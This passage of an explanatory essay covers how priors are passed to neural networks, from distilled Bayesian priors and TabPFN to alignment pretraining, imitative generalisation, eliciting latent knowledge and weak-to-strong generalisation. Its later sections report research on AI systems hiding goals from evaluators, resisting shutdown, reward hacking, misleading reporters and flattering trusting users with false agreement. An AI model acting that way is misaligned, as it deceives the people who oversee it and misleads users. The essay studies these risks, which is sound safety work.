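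The meta-trained network came close to the Bayesian program's score when given the same number of examples. An identical network with random initial weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program to reach a given score. The Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days to learn a language. The meta-trained network took between 10 milliseconds and five minutes, not counting its earlier training on the 25,000 practice languages.

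The network could also learn from 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, which was more text than the Bayesian program could handle. The formal languages used at most ten symbols, but the English text had a vocabulary of 17,096 words, so McCoy and Griffiths replaced the network's first and last layers with random ones and kept the layers between them.

They measured each network's *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave a model as uncertain about the next word as it is. The meta-trained network reached 19.66 and the one with random initial weights 19.75, a statistically reliable but tiny difference. The bias often helped more when there was less training text. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reported in their preprint that a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text reached 51.2 with the bias and 57.4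 without it.

The bias also helped in most tests of deeply nested sentences. One test measured whether a network gave "is blue" a higher probability as the ending of "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen" than of "The book was on the chair in the room by the kitchen". The gains were small and inconsistent across many other points of grammar. A published comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, denies that the simulations show rapid learning of English. The tiny difference on the full text gives this objection some support, but the objection doesn't affect the results on formal languages.

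McCoy and Griffiths also tried transformers, but the distillation worked less well. They suggest this is because LSTMs, the older type of network they mainly used, are better at some of the operations in their formal languages. Designers who want to pass on a bias may therefore have to know which biases a particular architecture can learn. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the method beyond language, to logical concepts such as "the first feature is 0 and the third is 1".

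### Was it the intended prior?

A network can gain a useful bias without gaining the one its designer intended. McCoy and Griffiths tested for this by removing operations from the program that generates languages. Networks that had never trained on repetition needed more examples to learn languages that contain it, as expected if training had passed on the content of the prior.

McCoy and Griffiths had expected practice with matching parts to make a network more likely to predict that an English sentence it had just read would be repeated. The meta-trained networks did show this tendency, but those that had practised without matching parts showed it just as much. McCoy and Griffiths conclude that distillation reliably passes on the intended bias for tasks like those used in meta-learning, but that its effects on other tasks are harder to predict.

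Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubt that networks acquire a preference for simplicity even on formal languages. They meta-trained some networks mostly on simple languages and others mostly on complex ones. If the networks had adopted these languages as a prior, the second group should have learned worse afterwards, but the two groups did about equally well. Meta-training on a single language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000, provided that language required a useful skill such as counting. One such language consists of the strings ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC and so on.

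Goodale and colleagues think that meta-learning gives a network reusable parts, such as a counter, that make later languages easier to learn. When they repeated the training with a type of network that cannot form such counters, meta-learning did not help it. They did not look inside the successful networks for a counter, so their explanation remains a well-supported guess. It also fits the experiment in which McCoy and Griffiths removed repetition, since nothing in that training would lead a network to develop a part that handles repetition.

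Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, criticise the test because an F-score based on the 25 most common strings reveals little about rare ones. They took one of the 40 published networks, trained it on the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, and checked whether it predicted that a string with n A's should end after n B's.

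| Training strings | Largest n in training | F-score | Largest n the network got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

The Bayesian program finds the true rule, which works for every n. The network goes well beyond its training strings, but it fails at about the same length however many examples it has. Only about one string in five million in this language has an n above 38, so training data almost never contain such strings, and the learner's bias has to determine how it handles them. A real preference for short rules would have led to the right answer.

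Well and colleagues also found that the network's success depended on stopping training early. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it for at most 15 passes through small training sets. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network increasingly memorised its examples and did worse on new strings. A network's starting point can lose influence with each step of training, unlike a Bayesian prior, which keeps its influence however many times the learner goes over the same data.

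They conclude that the method supplies a favourable starting point rather than a prior. Defenders can reply that a good starting point combined with brief training acts somewhat like a prior, because the learner can reach only solutions near where it began. Well and colleagues answer that the mathematical result behind this holds for much simpler models, and that nothing guarantees that the nearby solutions are the ones the designer's prior would favour. The bias helped either way, but a designer who relies on it should expect further training to weaken it.

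### Learning from invented tables

Another method keeps the network's weights fixed on new tasks, so further training cannot weaken the bias. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023 and improved in a 2025 *Nature* paper, makes predictions from tables. For instance, given a table of patients with known diagnoses, it can predict a new patient's diagnosis. Its designers trained it on invented tables, about 130 million of them according to *TabClustPFN* (2026).

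A program generates each table from a random diagram of causes and effects. In one diagram, A might influence B and C, which both influence D. The program picks a random formula for each arrow, feeds in random numbers, and records the results row by row, in columns that have no assigned meaning. It also varies the amount of noise and mixes numbers with categories, because real tables have these features. The network then trains by predicting answers that the program has hidden.

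A simple case shows how this practice can teach Bayesian reasoning. Suppose half of the invented tables contain "yes" in 90% of their rows and the other half contain it in 10%. The network sees one row, and it says "yes". Nine out of ten tables that begin this way are of the first kind, so the chance that the next row also says "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network that learns to predict hidden answers well will settle on 82%, because that is how often "yes" follows. The general formula is

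p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ,

where D is the part of the table with known answers, x is the new row, y is its answer, and φ is a process that could have generated the table. Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a realistic prior, but the network learns to approximate it.

The usual methods for tables combine many decision trees and have to train on each new table. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), TabPFN outperforms such methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In the *Nature* paper, Hollmann and colleagues reported that on classification tasks it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. Its designers needed a rough idea of how real tables come about, but they didn't need medical knowledge for it to learn from medical tables.

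That rough idea is also the main limit on the method. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), models of this kind work well to the extent that a real table resembles the invented ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables, which is why the latest models, such as TabPFN-3, draw on more diverse generators. *TabICLv2* (2026) notes that another model learned from real tables instead and was competitive, so an invented prior is not always necessary.

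Designers often cannot tell in advance which generator will work. *Mitra* (2025) lists three signs of a good one: a model trained only on its tables does well on real data, its tables are varied, and models trained on other generators predict those tables poorly. Checking the first sign means trying the generator out and selecting it by its results. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) uses a more direct check, measuring whether each real task has a similar invented one, but treats this only as a diagnostic and not as an explanation of how the models work. It is also hard to tell how much the generator contributes to a model's performance. According to *Shaping the Prior* (2026), the second version of TabPFN changed both the generator and the architecture, so nobody can attribute its gains to the prior alone.

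A generator can prepare a network for some kinds of distribution shift. *TabICLv2* describes a variant of TabPFN trained on synthetic tables whose underlying cause-and-effect relationships change over time. The designer must anticipate roughly how real data changes, but does not need to know what will change.

### From brackets to English

Formal languages can also help transformers more simply than through meta-learning. Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) describes experiments that added a stage before pretraining. A transformer about the size of GPT-2 first learned a formal language with a single structural principle, and then a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque. How well it learned each human language showed how useful the principle was as a bias.

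Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, call this extra stage *pre-pretraining*. They proposed that a formal language helps if it contains dependencies like those in human language and a transformer can compute it. In "( { } )", for example, each closing bracket has to match an earlier opening bracket, much as "are" has to match "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet are lost".

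Formal languages with both properties worked better than others. Pre-pretraining let a model with a billion weights predict as well as one trained only on about 1.6 billion tokens of human language, with a token budget 33% smaller. The pre-pretrained model also generalised better on grammar. Some components it developed on the formal language remained important for its grammar afterwards. This resembles Goodale and colleagues' account, in which early practice supplies reusable parts.

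McCoy and Griffiths had found that training on all 25,000 of their languages together worked much worse than meta-learning. The two results need not conflict, because the experiments used different architectures, formal languages and tests. Pre-pretraining reduced the amount of data needed, but the experiment does not show that it would still help a model trained on thousands of times as much text. If it did not, little would be lost, since the model could learn grammar from the text itself.

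### Texts about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data for language models includes many texts about AI systems, such as science fiction about machines that turn on their makers and research papers about systems that deceive their users. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such texts affect how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They call a model's tendency to choose good or bad actions in this role its *alignment prior*. This use of "prior" is looser because it refers to a distribution over actions, not hypotheses.

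The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents, written by language models, that showed AI systems acting in high-stakes situations, badly for one model and well for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the text and took forms such as news stories, research papers and film plots.

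Tice and colleagues measured behaviour with 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, the model has to design its own successor, and can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from the evaluators. The bad option usually offers an advantage, such as more resources or protection from being shut down. Some questions came from articles about AI safety, and the invented documents covered similar situations. Others came from textbooks, and Tice and colleagues generated no documents for them.

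| Text used in training | Bad choices, questions from articles | Bad choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% may reflect weak preferences more than a firm tendency to misbehave. The scores of 9% and 6% are far from chance, so the documents did teach the model something. The result on the textbook questions is particularly useful because the model could not have just copied a matching document. However, the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and from the same field of literature.

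Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same *post-training*, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included documents about well-behaved AI. So this amount of later training did not remove the effect. Adding about a tenth as many of these documents, only in the last 1% of training before post-training, produced nearly the same result, with 15.2% bad choices compared with 13.2% when they were included from the start. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

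A designer who went only by what the texts described would not have predicted two other results. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The model that had read about good behaviour became slightly worse after post-training, which they attribute to safety examples that dealt mostly with users' harmful requests and not with deception or the pursuit of power.

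The tests were also simple. The models answered one question at a time and took no actions, and Tice and colleagues say the tests measured the models' inclinations, not their ability to act on them. They did not try reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that developers now use heavily, and they had the resources for only one run of each model.

### Where the effect breaks down

Language models sometimes become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not prevent this.

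Later safety training can fail to carry over as well. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, an AI company, in which a model became misaligned under realistic training conditions. Standard safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved when it had to carry out tasks on its own. The model had learned to associate cheating for a reward with being bad in general. Documents in the style of pretraining text broke that association, and the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Data can evidently shape a model's behaviour, but good behaviour in one kind of situation is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

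Bayesian reasoning shows why some differences between priors are hard to remove with any text. Suppose one hypothesis is that AI assistants behave well, and another is that they behave well until they have an unmonitored chance to misbehave. If a document is equally likely under both hypotheses, it doesn't change their relative probability. A learner that began with odds of three to one would still have those odds after reading a million such documents.

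Documents that describe tempting opportunities can do more. If an AI system of the second kind would take 1% of its opportunities, then 500 accounts of declined opportunities would have a probability of only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7% under the second hypothesis. The odds would rise from 3 to 1 to more than 450 to 1. But the people who write the documents have to think of the opportunities. A more capable system may meet some that they did not imagine, and both hypotheses about how it would act in those cases would remain possible. Training is also only roughly Bayesian, so real models could do better or worse than this calculation suggests.

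Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that most methods for aligning AI systems work by changing the training data. The data influence the training process, which produces some internal structure in the network, and this structure determines how the network behaves in new situations. Researchers understand these links poorly. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on other inputs.

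Even data that clearly favour the right behaviour may not produce it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learners such as neural networks. For Bayesian learning from n examples, each candidate solution has a score of approximately

n × ℓ + λ × ln n,

where ℓ is its average error on the examples and λ measures its complexity. The learner prefers the solution with the lowest score. Suppose the intended solution has ℓ = 0.10 and λ = 20, while a simpler, misaligned one has ℓ = 0.11 and λ = 10. With 1,000 examples, the intended solution scores about 238 and the misaligned one 179, so the learner prefers the misaligned one although it fits the data less well. With 100,000 examples, the scores are about 10,230 and 11,115, and the preference is reversed.

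More data therefore help if the two solutions make different predictions about them. If both fit equally well, n × ℓ is the same for both and the simpler solution is favoured however many examples there are. The theorem describes Bayesian learning, and networks trained by gradient descent may behave differently, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. They also consider the objections that alignment may not require a theory of how data shape networks, or that such a theory may be out of reach. They reply that relying on trial and error is too risky with a powerful technology. The results of Tice and colleagues show that trial and error can achieve a good deal, but some of those results are unexplained, as one would expect if we poorly understand how data shape networks.

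### How much the designer had to know

None of these designers needed to be able to do the final task. McCoy and Griffiths had to recognise that repetition and nesting matter in language and write a program that produces them, but they did not have to write a grammar of English. TabPFN's designers had to describe how tables might arise, but not what any real table means. Tice and colleagues had language models write the documents.

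Designers who want to shape conduct also need to know which actions are good. The documents could encourage good actions only because somebody had specified them. That is easy when the bad option is to deceive the developers. It is harder when experts disagree or when the designer can't understand the consequences, and in those cases the designer may choose texts that teach the wrong lesson.

A bias passed on in this way also might not last in a system far more capable than its designer. In the English experiment, the bias had almost no visible effect on perplexity when the model was trained on the full text, and highly capable systems learn from vastly more data. Losing a useful bias is mostly harmless for skill, because good data can take its place. But later training could replace a good bias about conduct with a bad one, for example by rewarding a system for finishing tasks by any means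 that its evaluators fail to notice.

Tice and colleagues cite work in which models resisted further training and fell back on tendencies from pretraining. This effect seemed to grow with the size of the model and the amount of data. If this trend continues, both good and bad early biases could last longer in more capable systems.

A more capable system might also apply what it has read differently. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a concern from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, about models that begin to think of themselves as superhuman AI. Much writing about superhuman AI describes disaster, so a model that had learned to act like a well-behaved assistant might start to draw on much darker examples. Tests on a model with 6.9 billion weights cannot settle this, because such a model is less capable than the people who trained it and has no reason to see itself as superhuman.

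## Can people pass their own way of generalising to a system that knows more than they do?

McCoy and Griffiths passed on a preference for a few patterns, such as nesting and repetition. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a more ambitious plan to pass on people's whole sense of which generalisations are reasonable. He argued that anyone who fits a neural network to data is implicitly using a prior that a sensible person would not hold. In his view, this mismatch wastes data and is a safety problem.

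*Notes on Learning the Prior* explains two reasons he gave for calling it a safety problem. First, on questions people cannot check, a network could learn to give whatever answer they will accept, like the assistant trained on ratings. This policy may well be simpler than predicting accurately, since it involves only information that people can verify, and a learner that prefers simplicity would then adopt it. Second, a network might acquire an unrelated goal and predict well only as a means to it. Such a network could stop predicting well once nobody could correct it.

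In both cases the bad hypothesis fits the training data as well as the good one, so the choice between them depends only on the prior. Christiano therefore wanted to replace the network's prior over hypotheses with a human one.

### Searching for a text that people believe

His method is called *learning the prior* or *imitative generalisation*. Suppose people have a large set of labelled cases, D, and want labels for a different set, D*. D might contain forecasts from past years, and D* questions about the future. If D were small, people could read it, draw their own lessons and label D* themselves, but D may contain billions of examples.

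Christiano's solution is to search for a text Z that contains the lessons a person would have drawn from D. Z might include rules for extrapolating trends, some background facts and estimates of important quantities. The search looks for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over every case x in D and its known label y. Prior(Z) is how probable people think the text is before they see the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give to the label y for the case x if they took everything in Z to be true. People can make both judgements without reading the dataset, because they need to consider only one text, or one text and one case, at a time.

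The search needs far more judgements than people have time to make, so neural networks learn to imitate human judgements. Once the search has found the best text, Z*, people use it to label a random sample of the new cases. Another network learns from those labels and then labels the rest.

These imitating networks also have strange priors, but Christiano argues that a strange prior does most of its harm under distribution shift. Here each network trains on a random sample of the cases it will judge, and people generalise from the old cases to the new ones.

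### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, gives an example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. People want to sort photographs of dogs by breed but don't know the breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, while some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. A network might learn to label any picture with many white pixels in its lower half as a husky. People who have never heard of huskies would still find it odd for a dog's breed to depend on the ground it stands on.

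The table adds invented scores to Barnes's example. They are natural logarithms of probabilities, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Candidate text | Prior score | Fit to the labelled photographs | Total | Label for a husky on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −5 | −40 | −45 | Husky |
| A husky is any dog in a picture whose lower half is mostly white | −20 | −40 | −60 | Some other breed |

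Both texts fit the photographs equally well, so their relative probability depends only on the prior. A difference of 15 makes the first text e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as probable as the second.

However, a bad text can overcome the prior if it fits the data slightly better. Suppose the snow rule leads people to give the correct label a probability of 95% on each photograph, while the wolf description leads them to give it only 90%, because other breeds also look like wolves. Each photograph then favours the snow rule by ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.054, so 278 photographs are enough to cancel the difference of 15, and a real dataset could contain millions. One labelled husky on grass would help a good deal. If the snow rule gave "husky" a probability of 1% there and the wolf description gave it 90%, that photograph would favour the wolf description by 4.5. So people's prior protects them best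 when the misleading rule has no real advantage on the data.

Barnes admits that nobody needs this method for dogs, since people could use a guide to the breeds or study the labelled photographs. The method would be worth using only where the pattern is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

### How much would the text have to hold?

In those harder cases, Z has to contain roughly everything an ordinary network would learn from D. Otherwise the ordinary network would predict better, and developers would have a reason to use it instead.

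Words may be a poor way to store that much knowledge. People learn to recognise a dog breed more easily from pictures than from a description, and Barnes doubts that anyone could write usable instructions for predicting how a protein folds. She imagines a blind person labelling photographs by following a text, which would have to explain how to calculate edges from pixels, then shapes from edges, and so on. Searching over long texts is also hard. Gradient descent works on a network because a small change to a weight causes a small change in the error, but a sentence can't be adjusted in a comparable way.

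Barnes suggests instead that Z could be a neural network with notes attached, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". The blind person could then run the network and read which detectors had responded. But the notes could be false. If somebody labelled a snow detector "husky detector", people who trusted the label would get just as many training photographs right. Barnes hopes the prior would count against such a label, because people would find it implausible once they saw that the supposed husky detector took no input from the detectors for ears, tails or fur.

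This version is close to *microscope AI*, a proposal by the researcher Chris Olah to train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge without running the network on the task. Both plans require putting what a large network knows into a form people can understand, and such a form may not exist.

Christiano at first imagined that Z could be much larger than a neural network. A second network would produce any part of it on request, so that nobody had to write it all down. About a year later he had largely given up on this idea. He thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network trained on D, and worried that this might only restate the original problem. In 2022 Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, also thought Z would probably end up being a network's weights.

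If Z can refer to a network, it can tell people to copy the output of a big neural network. Barnes pointed out in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that this text would do extremely well on D. People would then be trusting the same opaque generalisation they had set out to avoid. The prior has to penalise this text heavily enough to keep it from being chosen, but it is unclear how large the penalty should be, because too large a penalty might also exclude good texts that leave some details to a network. Barnes said at the time that nobody had a reasonable version of the method yet.

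### Can people judge a text they cannot finish?

Even a text in plain English could be too long for a person to assess, so Christiano proposed giving people AI helpers. In *amplification*, a person breaks a question into parts and passes these to AI systems. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. With such help, Z could be as long as a library, and a person would need to see only the passages relevant to each case.

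That may work for P(y | x, Z), because labelling a picture of one dog requires only the passages about similar dogs. It is less convincing for Prior(Z), which concerns the whole library. If Z makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the claims are either all true or all false, the chance is 99%. The probability depends on how the claims are connected, and nobody can keep the connections among 1,000 claims in mind at once.

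Irving considered whether people could calculate the probability that a whole set of claims is true from judgements about small groups of them. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can fail. The claims that the roll is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" each have a probability of 1/2. Any two are both true with a probability of 1/4, and all three are true with a probability of 1/4, since a 1 satisfies them all. If the third claim is instead "2 or 3", the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same, but all three claims can never be true together. A dishonest debater could therefore defend an impossible set of claims by citing only facts about pairs.

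Defenders of the method reply that people could judge which of two versions of Z is more plausible, which is much easier than producing an absolute probability. They add that people could adopt a neural network's prior if they came to think it was better than their own. These approaches would make the human prior easier to extract but not necessarily good, since people often misjudge even simple claims.

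People would rely on the AI helpers when labelling the new cases, but the helpers are themselves trained networks. If they trained only on D, a network would again be generalising across a distribution shift. Christiano replied that the helpers should train on questions from both sets, or that people should use separate helpers for each. Either option avoids the shift as long as people can supervise the helpers on the new questions, a problem that debate and amplification have to solve anyway.

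Training and testing on the same kind of case can also miss rare failures. Suppose a network gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 questions on average. It has about a 90% chance of giving none in 1,000 training questions, but about a 63% chance of giving at least one in the next 10,000. Christiano accepted that his method constrains only the average quality of the answers. He still thought this was progress, because people with a good Z can at least recognise a bad answer when they look for one. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that the method does little to prevent a network from acquiring a hidden goal.

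### When the best model has no diamonds in it

Christiano and two colleagues examined a more basic obstacle in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a December 2021 report. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show, and a second component, the reporter, answers people's questions about the vault. A thief might put a fake picture in front of a camera and take the diamond. An honest reporter would say the diamond was gone, because it would draw on the system's own model of the vault, which contains this fact. Another reporter would work out what a person watching the video would believe, and say the diamond was safe. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so they fit the training data equally well.

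Imitative generalisation is meant to give people the system's knowledge. They would adopt the best available changes to their own picture of the world and then answer the questions themselves. But in the report's counterexample, the best predictive model drops familiar concepts altogether. It might describe the vault in terms that correspond to no object a person would recognise, with nothing that stands for "diamond" or "thief". People who adopted this model could predict the video but would no longer know how to say whether the diamond was there.

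The report doesn't treat this as final. If someone gave us the program that simulates our universe, we might find ourselves in it within a few years, even though writing it would have taken us tens of thousands. The right correspondence between a model's terms and our own might likewise be obvious once we found it. But it is hard to say in advance how we would recognise it for any model we might receive.

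The report then discusses whether a designer could favour the honest reporter without knowing the correspondence, by adding a bias to training such as a penalty on complexity. To work out what a person would believe, a reporter needs a copy of the person's entire picture of the world. An honest reporter needs to know only where each concept sits in the system's model, which sounds simpler. But this task can grow as the system's model becomes larger and stranger, while the size of the person's picture does not depend on the system. Beyond some point, the penalty would favour the reporter that tells people what they already believe, so it could fail for systems more capable than their designers, which are the ones it is intended for.

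Christiano and his colleagues considered a penalty on computing time more promising. An honest reporter can reuse work the system has already done to predict the video, while a reporter that imitates a person has to do the person's reasoning from scratch. The honest reporter loses this advantage if that reasoning takes little computation on the training questions, so the designer would need sufficiently hard questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem of how to make a system honest about things hidden from the person who asks.

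### Readable prompts instead of weights

Imitative generalisation remained a proposal for years, but researchers have recently tested something like it. Biddulph and Carroll's *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes work from summer 2025, and they released an improved version in June 2026. They improved a language model's *system prompt*, the written instructions it receives before each task, without changing the model's weights.

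They used GEPA, in which a language model attempts many tasks under the current prompt and a reward function scores the attempts. A second language model reads the attempts and their scores, then writes a better prompt. The process repeats, keeping the prompts whose attempts score highest. Anything learned this way has to be in the prompt, where people can read it.

Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose flawed reward functions. In one experiment, simulated users asked about false or far-fetched ideas, such as whether their floor tiles were tracking them. The reward was higher for agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past, and for correcting those who usually checked it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to do this, but the model's written reasoning very rarely mentioned that it treated the two groups differently. The optimised prompt described the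 whole procedure, including how to recognise trusting users and what to tell them.

Because the strategy was in plain English, it could also be edited. In the experiments, another language model deleted the objectionable instructions and kept useful advice in the rest of the prompt. Scores on the flawed reward generally fell, performance on what the researchers wanted rose, and the original model exploited the flaw less often.

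One commenter on the post noted the strong similarity to imitative generalisation and knew of no earlier experiments on that idea. The prompt corresponds to Z, but people's judgement enters at a different point. In Christiano's plan, people's views of what is plausible guide the whole search, whereas here the reward guides the search and a person reads only the result. The prompts are readable because the language model that writes them learned from human text. Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that a different optimiser could produce apparently random strings of symbols that work just as well.

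Other limits match the earlier objections. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Showing the prompt writer examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. A few edited prompts still caused some of the bad behaviour indirectly. For instance, an instruction to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model endorse users' delusions. If a model already exploits a flaw without any instruction, the prompt need not mention the exploit.

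*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) adds an explicit prior to the search for prompts. It uses a prompt's perplexity under a language model to bound how much worse the prompt might do on new cases than on the examples used to choose it, and then favours prompts with a better bound. Wilson's simpler bound shows why this can help. If a prompt has 50 tokens, each about as hard to predict as a choice among eight, its prior probability is 8⁻⁵⁰. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound on the drop in performance is then about 7 percentage points. For 50 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is about 17 points.

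The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is only a rough substitute for a person's judgement of how likely it is to be true. "Huskies are the dogs standing on snow" is a fluent sentence. A prior based on fluency would exclude gibberish but do little to separate the snow rule from the wolf description, so a person would still have to choose between them.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

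A simpler approach is to label the cases that people can judge, train the more capable system on those labels, and hope that it generalises well. Nobody can yet test this on a system that is far better than people at most tasks. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested an analogous case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training a large language model on labels from a smaller one.

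They first trained the small model on correct labels for half of the training cases. It then labelled the other half, with some mistakes, and the large model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when the student does better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues measured it by

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

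where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the large model achieves with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that merely copied its teacher would recover none of it.

The models ranged from very small to GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best at the time but is far behind current systems. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, students consistently beat their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of it, while some students of better teachers recovered over 40%.

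The worst results came from *reward modelling*, in which a model predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers use such predictions to train assistants, so this test was the closest of the three to teaching a system what people want. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. Even full recovery would have shown only that the student could predict people's preferences, not that it would act on them.

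Results on the language tasks improved a great deal when Burns and colleagues changed the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, including those that contradicted the teacher. For the largest student with the weakest teacher, the share of the gap recovered rose from roughly 25% to nearly 80%. In reward modelling, the student's accuracy against the correct labels rose early in training, then fell as the student began to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

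Burns and colleagues described two ways the analogy might understate the difficulty. Future systems will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The tasks were also ones people can do, and GPT-4's pretraining text probably included similar questions with correct answers. Skills that no person has would not appear there in the same way.

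Later work found that a distribution shift can reverse the effect. Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, report that simple weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its teachers when the cases differed from those the teachers had trained on. Results were better when the student learned how much to rely on each of several teachers. A system more capable than people would presumably meet many cases unlike those its teachers knew.

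### How much better can the student be?

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound that explains how a student can improve on its teacher. The theorem concerns predictions of a number and measures error by the average squared difference. It says that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

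If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The errors are squared differences, so 0.10 does not mean that one answer in ten is wrong.

The bound depends on several conditions. The student must choose from a convex set of possible predictors, meaning one that contains the average of any two of its members, and the correct predictor must be in that set. The student must also find the member closest to the teacher's predictions, which in effect requires plenty of data. All the errors in the theorem are measured on the same kind of case.

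A small example shows where the gain comes from. A teacher estimates a dog's weight from two photographs and guesses 21 kg and 15 kg. The dog weighs 20 kg, so the teacher's average squared error is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. The student knows that both photographs show the same dog, so it must give the same weight for both. The closest it can get to the teacher's guesses is 18 kg, which has an average squared difference from them of (9 + 9)/2 = 9. The student's own squared error is 4, which equals the teacher's error minus that difference (13 − 9).

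The student improved because it knew that a dog has only one weight, which it did not learn from the teacher. A student without this constraint could have matched the teacher's guesses of 21 and 15 perfectly and gained nothing. The student did not remove all of the error, because the teacher's guesses were on average 2 kg too low and nothing the student knew about dogs revealed that.

The student's bias can also be wrong. If the photographs show two different dogs that weigh 21 kg and 15 kg, the teacher is perfect and the student's error is 9. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because the student's set doesn't contain the correct predictor. A designer can measure how much the student and teacher disagree without knowing any correct answers, but can't tell from that whether the student has corrected the teacher's errors or introduced its own.

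Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to other measures of error, including the one developers normally use to train classifiers. This makes the theorem more relevant to language models, though the student must still be able to learn the right answer.

### A chess program that outplayed the players it copied

AlphaZero surpassed people by playing against itself. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a transformer only to predict the next move in games between human players, so it never learned from winning. One version was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 on the website Lichess, a modest level, but it played at about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95% of the points.

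The improvement depended on how the program chose its moves. A network trained to imitate gives every legal move a probability. If it picks moves at random according to those probabilities, it makes mistakes about as often as the players do. Zhang and colleagues lowered the *temperature*, a setting τ that replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the players chose the best move 50% of the time and two worse moves 30% and 20% of the time. At τ = 0.5 the program plays the best move 66% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 it does so over 99% of the time, almost as if the players had voted on every move.

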